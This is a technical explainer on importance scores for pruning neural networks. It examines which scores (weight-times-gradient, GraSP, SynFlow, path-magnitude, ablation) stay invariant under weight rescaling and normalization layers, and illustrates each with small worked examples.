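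This score is invariant because tDw = D(tw), so corresponding points on the paths from zero to w and from zero to Dw are also rescaled copies of each other. At each point, rescaling divides the gradient by λ_i, but it also multiplies the factor w_i outside the integral by λ_i, so the two changes cancel. Invariance also depends on where the path starts. Zero weights remain zero under rescaling, but paths from a fixed random initialization would not be rescaled copies of each other unless the initialization were rescaled too.

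In the small network, multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the output by t², giving 5t². The derivative for u₁ is then (5t² − 4)·t, and its score is

2·∫₀¹ (5t³ − 4t) dt = 2·(5/4 − 2) = −1.5.

The scores are −1.5 for each of the first neuron's weights and −2.25 for each of the second's. They add up to −7.5, the exact change in loss from the all-zero network (8) to the current one (0.5). The scores are negative because the weights reduce the loss over the whole path. Weight-times-gradient is positive because the output has overshot the target by the end of the path, where increasing any weight increases the loss.

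### A weight factor is not always enough

GraSP, a method for pruning networks before training, also multiplies by the weight, but its score is not invariant. Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, argue that pruning at initialization should preserve the network's ability to learn rather than its loss, because the untrained network does no better than chance. They measure this ability by gᵀg, the squared norm of the gradient, which is the rate at which gradient descent initially lowers the loss.

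A displacement δ changes gᵀg by about 2δᵀHg. Dropping the constant 2 and setting one weight θ_i to zero gives the GraSP score:

−θ_i(Hg)_i.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) states that weights with high scores should be pruned, which is the reverse of the usual convention. A negative score means that removing the weight would reduce the gradient norm, so the weights with the lowest scores are the most important.

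The effect of rescaling on the score follows from the transformation rules:

H'g' = (D⁻¹HD⁻¹)(D⁻¹g) = D⁻¹HD⁻²g,

and therefore

−θ'_i(H'g')_i = −θ_i·Σ_j h_ij·g_j/λ_j².

In GraSP's score for weight i, the factor from multiplying by the weight cancels, but each term j in the sum, including j = i, is still multiplied by 1/λ_j², where λ_j is the scale of weight j. The Hessian gives a coordinate-free number only when it is paired with two displacements. GraSP pairs it with one displacement, the removal of a weight, and uses the gradient in place of the other.

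For (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂), the original GraSP scores are (−34, −31, −46, −54). Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes them to about (−1,220, −820, −1,231, −1,239). The second neuron's scores change even though its weights and gradients don't. Halving u₁ and doubling v₁ instead gives (−31, −34, −46, −54), which changes the order, so GraSP would prune u₁ first rather than v₁.

The table compares the scores of the first neuron's weights before and after rescaling it by 10.

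| Score | u₁ before | v₁ before | u₁ after | v₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient magnitude | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Weight-times-gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fisher times squared weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| GraSP | −34 | −31 | −1,220 | −820 |

Both Wang and colleagues and *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization* (2021) point out that GraSP reduces to SNIP, up to the absolute value, if the identity matrix replaces the Hessian. That substitution depends on the scale, because a Hessian that is the identity in one network would be D⁻² in a rescaled copy.

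GraSP's lack of invariance is not necessarily a mistake. Gradient descent trains rescaled networks differently, so a score that predicts how well a network will train should be able to differ between them. However, the lack of invariance means that a GraSP score does not measure what the weight contributes to the function.

### Incoming and outgoing scores are equal

In every row of the table that rescaling leaves unchanged, u₁ and v₁ have the same score. For weight-times-gradient, this equality follows from the rescaling symmetry. Let θ_in be a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias, and θ_out its outgoing weights. For every positive c,

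L(c·θ_in, θ_out/c) = L(θ_in, θ_out).

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to c must be zero. At c = 1, this gives

θ_in·g_in − θ_out·g_out = 0,

where g_in and g_out are the gradients for the two groups and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The incoming and outgoing weight-times-gradient scores of a hidden neuron therefore have the same sum. Tanaka and colleagues call this a conservation law and prove it with the chain rule, by showing that each sum equals the neuron's activation-times-gradient.

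The law applies to signed sums, not individual weights. For example, a neuron could have two incoming weights with scores of 5 and −3 and one outgoing weight with a score of 2. Both signed sums are 2, but SNIP's absolute values would add up to 8 for the incoming weights and 2 for the outgoing weight.

The equality also affects how to score a whole neuron. Adding up the scores of all its weights counts its contribution twice, giving 4 for the first neuron instead of 2. The ranking stays the same if every neuron is scored this way, but comparing neurons scored on both sides with neurons scored on only one introduces a factor-of-two error.

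Tanaka and colleagues extend the law from neurons to whole layers. Suppose a set of weights separates the input from the output and has no unnecessary members. In a network without biases, the scores in that set add up to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the output. In the small network, this is 1·5 = 5. The incoming weights' scores add up to 2 + 3 = 5, and the outgoing weights' scores also total 5. In a network with biases, a layer's weight scores add up to the same value once the scores of the biases in that layer and all later layers are included.

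The conservation law also describes how weights change during training. If gradient descent takes very small steps, each weight changes at the rate −∂L/∂w, so half its square changes at the rate −w·∂L/∂w. The law therefore makes the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights change by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant. For the first neuron, this difference is 2² − 1² = 3. In the copy rescaled by 10, it is 399.99, and training without weight decay would keep it there.

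### Layer collapse

If every layer has the same total score, a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. For a total of 5, the average is 0.005 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.000005 in a layer of a million. A pruning method that compares scores across the whole network will therefore tend to remove weights from the larger layer first, regardless of what that layer does.

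At high compression this leads to layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights. No signal can then pass through that layer, so the network cannot learn. Tanaka and colleagues observed this in VGG-19, an image-classification network. SNIP and GraSP pruned the largest layer most heavily, whereas random pruning emptied the smallest layer first. The inverse relationship between layer size and average score held closely for both SNIP and GraSP, although the theorem applies exactly only to signed weight-times-gradient. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that SNIP removed nearly all the weights of one layer when pruning 99% of the network.

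Recomputing the scores after each small round of pruning helps because, as the largest layer shrinks, its remaining weights share the same total and their average score rises. Repeated scoring delayed collapse under SNIP but did not prevent it. Tanaka and colleagues prove that collapse is avoidable if the scores are positive, every layer has the same total, and each round, whenever possible, removes less total score than one layer contains. The last condition works because emptying a layer would remove its entire total. They designed the SynFlow score to meet these requirements.

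They suggest that training may play a similar role in iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains a network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of squared weights grows by the same amount in every layer, so training pushes the weight magnitudes towards the same inverse relationship with layer size. Repeated pruning can then correct for this relationship. This is a hypothesis, although their measurements on a trained VGG-19 fit it.

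Rescaling invariance does not prevent layer collapse. SNIP assigns the same scores to every rescaled copy of a network, so if it prunes every weight in a layer of one copy, it prunes the same layer in all of them.

### An invariant score can still be inaccurate

Weight-times-gradient predicts that removing the first neuron in the small network will change the loss by −2 and that removing the second will change it by −3, but ablation gives changes of 0 and +1.5. The predictions and their errors are the same in every rescaled copy. Ranking the neurons by the signed predictions would mean removing the second one first, which is the more harmful choice. Ranking them by absolute value happens to give the right order in this example.

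The error comes from the size of the step. Reducing the first neuron's contribution by 10% lowers the output from 5 to 4.8 and the loss by 0.18, close to the predicted 0.2. Removing the neuron completely takes the output past the target, where the loss starts rising again, and the slope at 5 can't be used to predict where that happens.

First-order scores can also be zero for weights that matter. If the target were 5 instead of 4, the loss and all the gradients would be zero, so weight-times-gradient would give every weight a score of zero. But removing the neurons individually would raise the loss by 2 and 4.5. The Optimal Brain Damage score predicts both increases exactly, because this loss is quadratic in each weight and the first-order term that the score drops is zero.

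Mozer and Smolensky encountered this problem in a network with two hidden neurons. One neuron had learned a rule that covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and the other handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the rule neuron got a relevance of 0.029 and the exception neuron 0.033. The network had learned the exception last, so the errors on the other fifteen inputs were smaller and contributed less to the gradient. Mozer and Smolensky switched to the absolute error for scoring, because its slope does not shrink as the output approaches the target. The rule neuron's relevance became 1.49 and the exception neuron's 0.17.

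Le Cun and colleagues tested their second-order score on a 2,578-parameter network that read handwritten postal codes. The predicted increase in loss agreed well with the measured one only up to about 800 deleted parameters. Beyond that, the interactions between parameters that they had ignored and the higher-order terms became more important.

Those interactions can matter even when only one weight is deleted. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Deleting the weight selected by Optimal Brain Damage left the network unable to learn the task, even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the others, which kept the error at zero without retraining.

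## What do normalization layers do to these scores?

A normalization layer adjusts the signals inside a network to a standard size, usually to make training faster and more stable. This cancels the scale of the weights that feed into the layer, so multiplying those weights by a positive number c doesn't change the network's output, even if we don't adjust the outgoing weights.

Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, takes the values z that one neuron produces on a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned gain γ and shift β:

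γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

Doubling the neuron's incoming weights doubles z, μ and σ, so the result stays the same.

For a worked example, take one neuron with weights w = (w₁, w₂), a gain of 1, a shift of 0, and a batch of four inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On this batch z has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Let the loss be the batch average of the first input times the neuron's normalized output. This simplifies to

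L = w₁/‖w‖.

At w = (3, 4) the length is 5 and the loss is 0.6. At (6, 8) the loss is still 0.6.

### Three identities

Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, call a group of weights w scale-invariant if L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, with all other parameters fixed. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c·∇L(cw) = ∇L(w). Doing so again gives the rule for the Hessian H:

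∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c².

If we instead differentiate with respect to c and set c = 1, we get

w·∇L(w) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector, and the signed weight-times-gradient scores of the group add up to zero.

In the example, the gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096) and the products are 0.384 and −0.384. At (6, 8) the gradient is half as large, (0.064, −0.048), and the products are unchanged.

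Ablating the two weights changes the loss by different amounts. Setting w₁ to zero lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0, a change of −0.6, while setting w₂ to zero raises it to 1, a change of +0.4. Weight-times-gradient predicts −0.384 and +0.384. Both signs are right, but the predictions within a group sum to zero, so in a group of two weights they must be equal in size, and SNIP's absolute values would tie. Adding the second-order term changes the predictions to −0.591 and +0.561, which is much more accurate for w₁ but less accurate for w₂.

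### What sets the length of the weights

The raw gradient of a scale-invariant group is inversely proportional to ‖w‖, which has no effect on the function. Training sets this length. Since the gradient is perpendicular to w, a gradient descent step with learning rate η lengthens the vector by Pythagoras' theorem:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Weight decay instead shrinks the weight vector. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, estimates that under plain gradient descent the vector's length settles at roughly the fourth root of η/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Making λ 16 times larger would then halve the length and, for weights pointing in the same direction, double the raw gradient.

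In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) derive a weight vector length of about √(ηC/2λ) for the AdamW optimizer, where C is the number of weights in the vector. By this formula, a neuron with four times as many inputs has a weight vector twice as long, which makes its raw gradient smaller for a reason unrelated to the neuron's role.

In experiments, these lengths depend on the training set-up. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that weight decay shrank two scale-invariant layers much more than the ordinary output layer of the same network. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that weight norms grew faster when they updated a batch-normalized network more often per step of experience. A raw-gradient ranking across scale-invariant layers therefore partly reflects how long each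 layer was trained and with what settings.

### Scoring a whole filter

Image networks usually prune filters. A filter is the set of incoming weights that produces one channel of the next layer's input. With batch normalization, each filter is its own scale-invariant group, so there are several ways to combine its weights' scores:

| Score for the group (w₁, w₂) | w = (3, 4) | w = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
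| Norm of the raw gradient | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Signed sum of weight-times-gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Sum of squares | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The signed sum is zero for every filter, even one that is essential to the network. Adding higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion does not help, because they are also zero in the direction that shrinks the whole filter. The loss stays constant along that direction until the weights reach zero.

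The last three scores avoid this cancellation. The final one, which Kim proposes for blocks of weights, equals the norm of the gradient after the weight vector is scaled to length 1. It measures how strongly the loss responds when the vector turns, not how much it changes when the filter is removed. For instance, at w = (5, 0), the neuron's output matches the first input perfectly and L = 1. Turning the vector slightly has no first-order effect on L, so every score in the table is zero, even though removing the neuron would reduce L to 0.

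A gate placed after the normalization layer avoids the problem. Molchanov and colleagues show that its squared first-order score is

(γ·∂L/∂γ + β·∂L/∂β)²,

which uses the gain and shift instead of the filter's weights. In the example ∂L/∂γ is 0.6, and removing the neuron does change the loss by exactly −0.6.

They also tested where to put the gate in ResNet-18, an image network. They compared the filter ranking from each score with the ranking from actually removing filters, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. For the first convolution in each block, the correlation was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalization and 0.275 with the gate before it. The zero-sum identity would explain the drop, although the paper does not make this connection. Batch normalization cancels any factor applied just before it, so the slope of the loss with respect to a gate there is zero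 whatever the filter does.

A variant that scores each example separately fell only from 0.775 to 0.642. This fits the same explanation, because batch normalization makes the contributions cancel over the whole batch, not within each example.

Summing squares over the filter's own weights gave an intermediate result of 0.726. In the larger ResNet-101, the average correlation within layers was 0.740 for this sum and 0.870 for the gate after normalization. Molchanov and colleagues note that squaring the signed sum works badly for large groups, which they attribute to gradients averaging towards zero as training converges. For filters that feed batch normalization in training mode, the signed sum is zero from the first step.

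### Training mode and inference mode

Batch normalization computes μ and σ from the current batch during training. At inference, it replaces them with fixed averages stored during training, so it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) gives the multiplier as the gain divided by the stored standard deviation.

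Suppose the example neuron has a stored mean of 0 and a stored standard deviation of 5. At w = (3, 4) it gives the same outputs in both modes, but in inference mode the loss is now L = w₁/5 and the scores differ:

| At w = (3, 4) | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | (0.128, −0.096) | (0.2, 0) |
| Weight-times-gradient | (0.384, −0.384) | (0.6, 0) |
| Change in loss on ablation | (−0.6, +0.4) | (−0.6, 0) |

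The two modes also give different ablation results. In training mode, removing w₂ reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 3, which amplifies the remaining signal. In inference mode, the layer still divides by 5, and w₂ has no effect on the loss. Training-mode scores are therefore the better match if the pruned network will recompute its statistics or train further. Inference-mode scores are better if it will run as it is.

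In inference mode, doubling the weights doubles the output unless we also double the stored standard deviation. Doubling both is another rescaling symmetry, and it leaves the weight-times-gradient scores at (0.6, 0). Each mode's scores are invariant under that mode's own symmetry, but the two modes give the same weights different scores.

A similar difference arises if a program recomputes σ for each batch but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Van Laarhoven writes the batch-normalization gradient this way. This gradient still scales as 1/c but is not generally perpendicular to the weights.

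In an appendix on pruning with batch normalization, Tanaka and colleagues state that multiplying the incoming weights by any nonzero factor leaves the layer's output unchanged. A negative factor would reverse the sign of the normalized signal, but the zero-sum identity only requires the output to stay the same for factors close to 1.

SynFlow's scores are weight-times-gradient products that can't be negative. In training mode, the scores of the weights before a batch normalization layer would add up to zero, so each score would have to be zero. Tanaka and colleagues therefore compute SynFlow in inference mode, which uses the layer's stored statistics. In an untrained network, these statistics still have their starting values, so using them effectively removes the normalization.

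The second concerns layer collapse, which they explained using the conservation law for ReLU neurons, which gives every layer the same total score. Batch normalization breaks that law because the signed scores in each normalized layer sum to zero. They still found that the average SNIP and GraSP scores of layers in a batch-normalized VGG-19 were inversely proportional to layer size, but the law no longer explains this pattern.

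SNIP and GraSP need training mode instead. Tanaka and colleagues scored all the methods in inference mode in an earlier version of their work, then found that training mode mattered for SNIP and GraSP, especially on larger datasets. The stored statistics used in inference mode cannot stabilize the gradients if they have not yet been updated on any data. The original SNIP and GraSP papers did not discuss the mode, although their code used training mode.

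### Integrated gradients can diverge

Integrated gradients from zero were invariant for ordinary ReLU neurons. With normalization they can be infinite. Suppose we shrink only the scale-invariant group w, multiplying it by a factor α that runs from 0 to 1. The gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w, so the score of weight i is

w_i·∂_iL(w)·∫₀¹ dα/α.

The integral is infinite, so every weight with a nonzero product gets an infinite score. In the example, the score is plus infinity for w₁ and minus infinity for w₂.

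Real layers divide by √(σ² + ε) instead of σ, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This makes the scores finite, but they depend on ε and on the length of the weights:

| Weights | ε | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 10⁻⁵ | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.6 |
| (3, 4) | 10⁻⁸ | 4.64 | −4.04 | 0.6 |
| (6, 8) | 10⁻⁵ | 3.58 | −2.98 | 0.6 |

The scores in each row have the correct sum, since removing both weights takes the loss from 0.6 to 0. The individual scores grow with the logarithm of ‖w‖²/ε. As long as the variance stays well above ε, each tenfold reduction in the weights along the path adds about 0.88 to the magnitude of each score. In the first row, about two thirds of w₂'s score comes from the part of the path where the weight vector is less than a tenth of its trained length.

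The scores depend on the path. If the gain shrinks along with the weights, its factor of α cancels the gradient's 1/α, and the scores are 0.384 and −0.384 for the weights and 0.6 for the gain.

*SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) uses a related score for pruning. It repeatedly multiplies a neuron's weights by a factor such as 0.95, computes weight norm times gradient norm at each step, and sums the results over all steps. For a scale-invariant filter, every step would contribute the same amount, so the total would rank filters exactly as the first step does and would grow without limit as the number of steps increased.

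In all their experiments, however, they first folded batch normalization into the weights, which removes the scale invariance. The extra steps did help under those conditions. With 85% of ResNet-56's parameters removed and no retraining, accuracy was 92.80% using the integrated score, 90.28% using norm times gradient at the starting point, and 28.31% using raw gradients.

The problem also disappears if the path does not lead to zero. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a low-rank update that fine-tuning adds to frozen weights. Its zero baseline applies only to the update, so the path runs from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. The gradient stays finite along this path unless the combined weights pass through zero.

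### Which weights share a scale

Normalization layers differ in which groups of weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Kosson and colleagues note that batch normalization allows this for each neuron's weights separately, while layer normalization allows it only for a whole layer's weights together. Weight normalization divides each neuron's weight vector by its length, so it also works per neuron. It uses no batch statistics, so it has no separate inference mode.

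Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer for a single example. If it directly follows a weight matrix, multiplying the whole matrix by c has no effect on the normalized output, but multiplying only one neuron's weights changes that neuron's contribution to the mean and standard deviation. Scaling the whole matrix therefore cannot reorder the raw gradients within it, but can move them all relative to those of other layers. The signed scores sum to zero over the matrix, but not necessarily over each neuron's weights.

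Subtracting the mean in layer normalization creates another symmetry. If we add the same number to every neuron's weight from a given input, all the neurons shift equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift, so the normalized output doesn't change. The gradients don't change either, but weight-times-gradient scores do, because the weights are different. For example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, but adding 5 to that input's weight in every neuron raises the score to 0.7.

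RMSNorm, a variant that many language models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it has no such freedom. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that RMSNorm can exactly replace layer normalization directly after a linear layer if the weights are suitably constrained. The replacement preserves the network's function but can change the scores.

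In many transformers, normalization comes before the weight matrices instead of after them. A pre-norm transformer places RMSNorm immediately before the query, key and value projections and before the input projections of the feed-forward layers (*MXNorm*, 2026). Doubling one of those matrices doubles its output, and there may not be a normalization layer after it to cancel the change.

RMSNorm normalizes the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Scaling one block's output matrix changes that block's share of the total. The scale-invariant group therefore includes everything that adds to the stream, namely the input embeddings and every block's output weights and biases. The invariance also requires a final normalization and an output layer that does not share weights with the embeddings.

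### Moving gains into the next layer

The gain creates a rescaling symmetry of its own when a linear layer comes next. If we multiply one coordinate's gain γ by c and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by c, the function stays the same. Choosing c = 1/γ sets the gain to 1 and moves its old value into the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) does this with RMSNorm before applying further function-preserving transformations.

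For example, if a gain of 4 is followed by a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, folding the gain into the weight leaves a gain of 1 and a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.05. The raw gradient shrinks by a factor of 4, but the product of the weight and its gradient stays at 0.1. Two copies of a language model, one with its gains folded in and one without, can therefore have different parameter rankings by raw gradient.

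*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to fold in layer normalization's shift as well, by adding βW to the next layer's bias. This step does change weight-times-gradient scores. For example, a normalized signal of 1 with a gain of 2 and a shift of 1 gives the next layer an input of 2·1 + 1 = 3. If that layer's weight is 0.5 and the loss rises by 1 per unit of the layer's output, the weight scores 0.5·3 = 1.5. After folding, the weight is 1 and its input is 1, so it scores 1, and the other 0.5 is added to the bias's score.

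Gains and shifts can be scale-invariant too. Arora and colleagues point out that when a batch-normalized layer is followed by ReLU and another batch-normalized layer, multiplying all of the first layer's gains and shifts by the same positive number doesn't change the network's output. The signed scores of those gains and shifts then add up to zero over the layer, although individual channels can still have large scores.

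### When the symmetry is only approximate

The constant ε breaks scale invariance slightly. At w = (3, 4) with ε = 10⁻⁵, the two products in the example add up to 0.00000024 instead of zero. If the weights shrink to (0.003, 0.004), the variance is comparable to ε and the sum rises to 0.14.

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and unnormalized final layers as further reasons why real networks are only approximately scale-invariant. Also, only the current gradient is perpendicular to the weights. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) notes that optimizers combine past gradients and rescale them by direction, so a score built from an optimizer's stored values need not sum to zero.

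Li checked the identity on a small language model by measuring the cosine of the angle between weights and gradient, which is zero when they are perpendicular. The average over 24 matrices was 0.0000 in one run and −0.0003 in another. This is weak evidence of scale invariance, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. For two random vectors the size of one of the model's feed-forward matrices (589,824 entries), the cosine is typically about 0.001 in absolute value. Multiplying each matrix by a constant and measuring the loss again would be a more direct test.

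## Which scores are invariant by construction, and what do they cost?

Rescaling can change all four weights of the small network, but it leaves the products u₁v₁ = 2 and u₂v₂ = 3 unchanged. A score that uses only these products is therefore invariant, and the same idea works in deeper networks.

### Path-lifting

A path is a sequence of connections from an input, through the hidden neurons, to an output. The path-lifting Φ(θ) has one entry per path, equal to the product of the weights along it. The small network has two paths, so Φ(θ) = (2, 3).

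A path through a rescaled neuron contains one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the scaling factors cancel in the product of weights along the path. Inputs and outputs are not rescaled, so no uncancelled factor remains at either end.

A bias has its own paths, which start at its neuron instead of at an input. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3 gives the entries 2·3 = 6 and −1·3 = −3. Rescaling the neuron by 10 leaves both entries unchanged, since 20·0.3 = 6 and −10·0.3 = −3.

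To get the network's output, we multiply the entry for each path whose neurons are all on by the input value where the path starts (or by 1 for a bias), then add the results. At x = 1 this gives 2·1 + 3·1 = 5. The entries alone don't determine the function, because we also need to know which neurons are on. Gonon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden neuron. The path product is 1 whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, but the network computes ReLU(x) in the first case and −ReLU(−x) in the second.

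### The path-magnitude score

Gonon and colleagues score a weight by adding up the absolute values of all the path entries that include it:

PathMag(i) = Σ |Φ_p(θ)|, summed over the paths p through weight i.

The same sum over all paths in the network is the ℓ1 path norm, ‖Φ(θ)‖₁, which is 5 in the small network. Setting u₁ to zero removes the first path and lowers the norm to 3, so u₁ scores 2. The scores for (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) are (2, 2, 3, 3).

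There is a way to get every score at once. For a path through weight θ_i, |Φ_p| is the product of the absolute values of the path's weights. Its derivative with respect to θ_i is the sign of θ_i times the absolute values of the other weights. Multiplying by θ_i puts the missing factor back:

θ_i·∂|Φ_p|/∂θ_i = |Φ_p|.

Paths that do not include θ_i contribute zero. Adding up over all paths gives

PathMag = θ ⊙ ∇‖Φ(θ)‖₁.

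Path-magnitude is therefore weight-times-gradient with the path norm in place of the loss. The two scores agree in the small network only because the input and the output error both equal 1 and all the weights are positive. If the target is 5, every weight-times-gradient score is zero, but path-magnitude is still (2, 2, 3, 3).

A single forward pass can compute the path norm without listing every path, which would be impossible in a large network. A network with 1,000 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and 10 outputs has about 3 million weights but 10¹³ paths. When every weight and bias is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to 1, the sum of the outputs is the path norm. Backpropagation through this pass then gives the gradient. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several signals, would drop some paths, so Gonon and colleagues replace them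 with sums during the calculation.

### The error bound

Path-magnitude comes with a guarantee. For any set of removed weights and any input x, the change in the network's output is at most

max(1, largest absolute value in x) × (sum of the removed weights' scores).

With several outputs, the bound applies to the sum of their absolute changes. The proof compares two networks through their path entries and requires that no weight has opposite signs in the two. Removal meets this condition because it never flips a sign. The single-neuron example above violates it, and its two networks compute different functions even though their path entries are identical.

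In the small network at x = 1, removing u₁ changes the output by 2, which equals the bound. Once u₁ is gone, the score of v₁ is zero, and removing v₁ as well doesn't change the output further. The bound for removing both is nevertheless 4, because it counts their shared path twice.

The bound can also be loose because it ignores cancellation. Suppose two neurons each have an incoming weight of 10, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every x, so removing both incoming weights doesn't change the output, but the bound at x = 1 is 20.

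### Computing times

Gonon and colleagues measured how long three scores take to compute on an A100 GPU. The table gives results for 1 and for 128 images where the time depends on the number of examples.

| Network | Weights | Forward pass (ms) | Magnitude (ms) | Optimal Brain Damage (ms) | Path-magnitude (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 1.7 / 133 | 0.5 | 13 / 60 | 14 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 2.3 / 198 | 1.4 | 31 / 675 | 61 |
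| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 3.6 / 142 | 3.2 | 51 / 155 | 32 |

Path-magnitude takes 10 to 44 times as long as weight magnitude, but all the times are well under a second. The Optimal Brain Damage column lists times for a fast random estimate of the Hessian diagonal, which is not invariant to rescaling. These times are only a rough guide, because for AlexNet with 128 images the estimate reportedly took less time than a forward pass, which it has to include.

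In the published version, Gonon and colleagues list the architectures that the theory covers, including convolutions, skip connections, pooling and batch normalization with stored statistics. The theory does not cover attention or batch normalization in training mode, where doubling a neuron's incoming weights leaves the output the same but doubles every path entry through the neuron.

### SynFlow uses the same path norm

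SynFlow, the method that Tanaka and colleagues designed to prevent layer collapse, starts from the quantity

R = 1ᵀ|W_L|···|W₂||W₁|1,

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of a network without biases, the bars mean entry-by-entry absolute values, and 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying out the matrices gives one term for every path, equal to the absolute value of its product. R is therefore the ℓ1 path norm. SynFlow scores each weight by w·∂R/∂w, so for the same weights it gives exactly the same scores as path-magnitude.

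The formula for R leaves out biases and pooling, which path-lifting includes. Tanaka and colleagues prune before training, in many small rounds, and recalculate the scores after each round. Gonon and colleagues prune a trained network in one step, although they expect updating the scores after each removal to work better.

SynFlow avoids layer collapse, where a layer is left empty, whenever possible, while the path-magnitude bound limits how much the output changes. Neither method provides the other's guarantee.

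### What the path scores miss without data

Neither method uses training examples. The scores therefore take little compute and suit pruning before training, but they don't reflect which paths are active on the data. If every input in a dataset is positive, a neuron with an incoming weight of −5 and an outgoing weight of 10 never switches on, and removing it changes no prediction. Its path-magnitude is still 50, ten times the path norm of the small network.

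Path-magnitude scores also depend on the units of the inputs. If an input feature changes from metres to millimetres, its values become 1,000 times larger, and dividing its weights by 1,000 keeps the predictions the same. Weight-times-gradient does not change, but the path-magnitude of those weights falls by a factor of 1,000. Standardizing the features makes the comparison more reasonable, but the choice of units still affects the ranking.

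### Removing a component's output

Ablation avoids these problems by running the network on real data. Kim scores a component by removing its output and measuring how far the model's raw output scores move. The formula for component j is

√(average over x of ‖z(x) − z₋ⱼ(x)‖²),

where z(x) is the list of output scores for input x and z₋ⱼ(x) is the same list without the component. In the small network at x = 1, the neurons' scores are 2 and 3, compared with changes in loss of 0 and 1.5.

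The ablation score is invariant if the ablation removes the same part of the computation in every member of the orbit. For example, basis mixing changes an attention head's value and output weights but not the head's contribution to the next layer, so removing that whole contribution gives the same score. Removing one of the head's internal coordinates does not give the same score, because after mixing that coordinate is a combination of several old ones.

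Invariance also depends on the replacement value. Zero preserves it under rescaling, and so does the component's own average output, because that average scales with the component. A fixed nonzero number breaks it. For example, if we replace the first neuron's output with 1, it contributes 1·1 = 1 in the original network but 1·0.1 = 0.1 in the copy rescaled by 10.

Ablation needs one forward pass per component over the chosen examples, plus one for the intact model. DistilBERT has 72 attention heads, so scoring all of them takes 73 passes. Scoring the 250,880 neurons in *Scalpel and Brush* would take 250,881. Ablating one component at a time can also miss redundancy. If either of two components can do a job alone, both may get low scores even though removing both would be harmful.

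### Variance times squared outgoing weights

For neurons that feed directly into the output layer, Asiaee gets a similar measurement without separate ablations. Suppose we replace neuron j's output a_j with a constant k, and let W_j be its outgoing weights. On each example, the model's output scores change by W_j·(k − a_j). The average squared change is

‖W_j‖²·average((k − a_j)²).

It is smallest when k is the neuron's average output, which gives the score

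Var(a_j)·‖W_j‖².

The constant can then move into the next layer's bias, so the neuron can be removed from the network. A neuron that always outputs 100 has a score of zero because a bias can replace it, whereas setting its output to zero might badly hurt the network's performance.

Suppose the small network receives the inputs 1 and 3. The first neuron outputs 2 and 6, with a variance of 4, and the second outputs 1 and 3, with a variance of 1. Multiplying each variance by the neuron's squared outgoing weight, 1 for the first and 9 for the second, gives scores of 4 and 9. If we rescale the first neuron by 10, its variance rises to 400 and its squared outgoing weight falls to 0.01, so its score is still 4.

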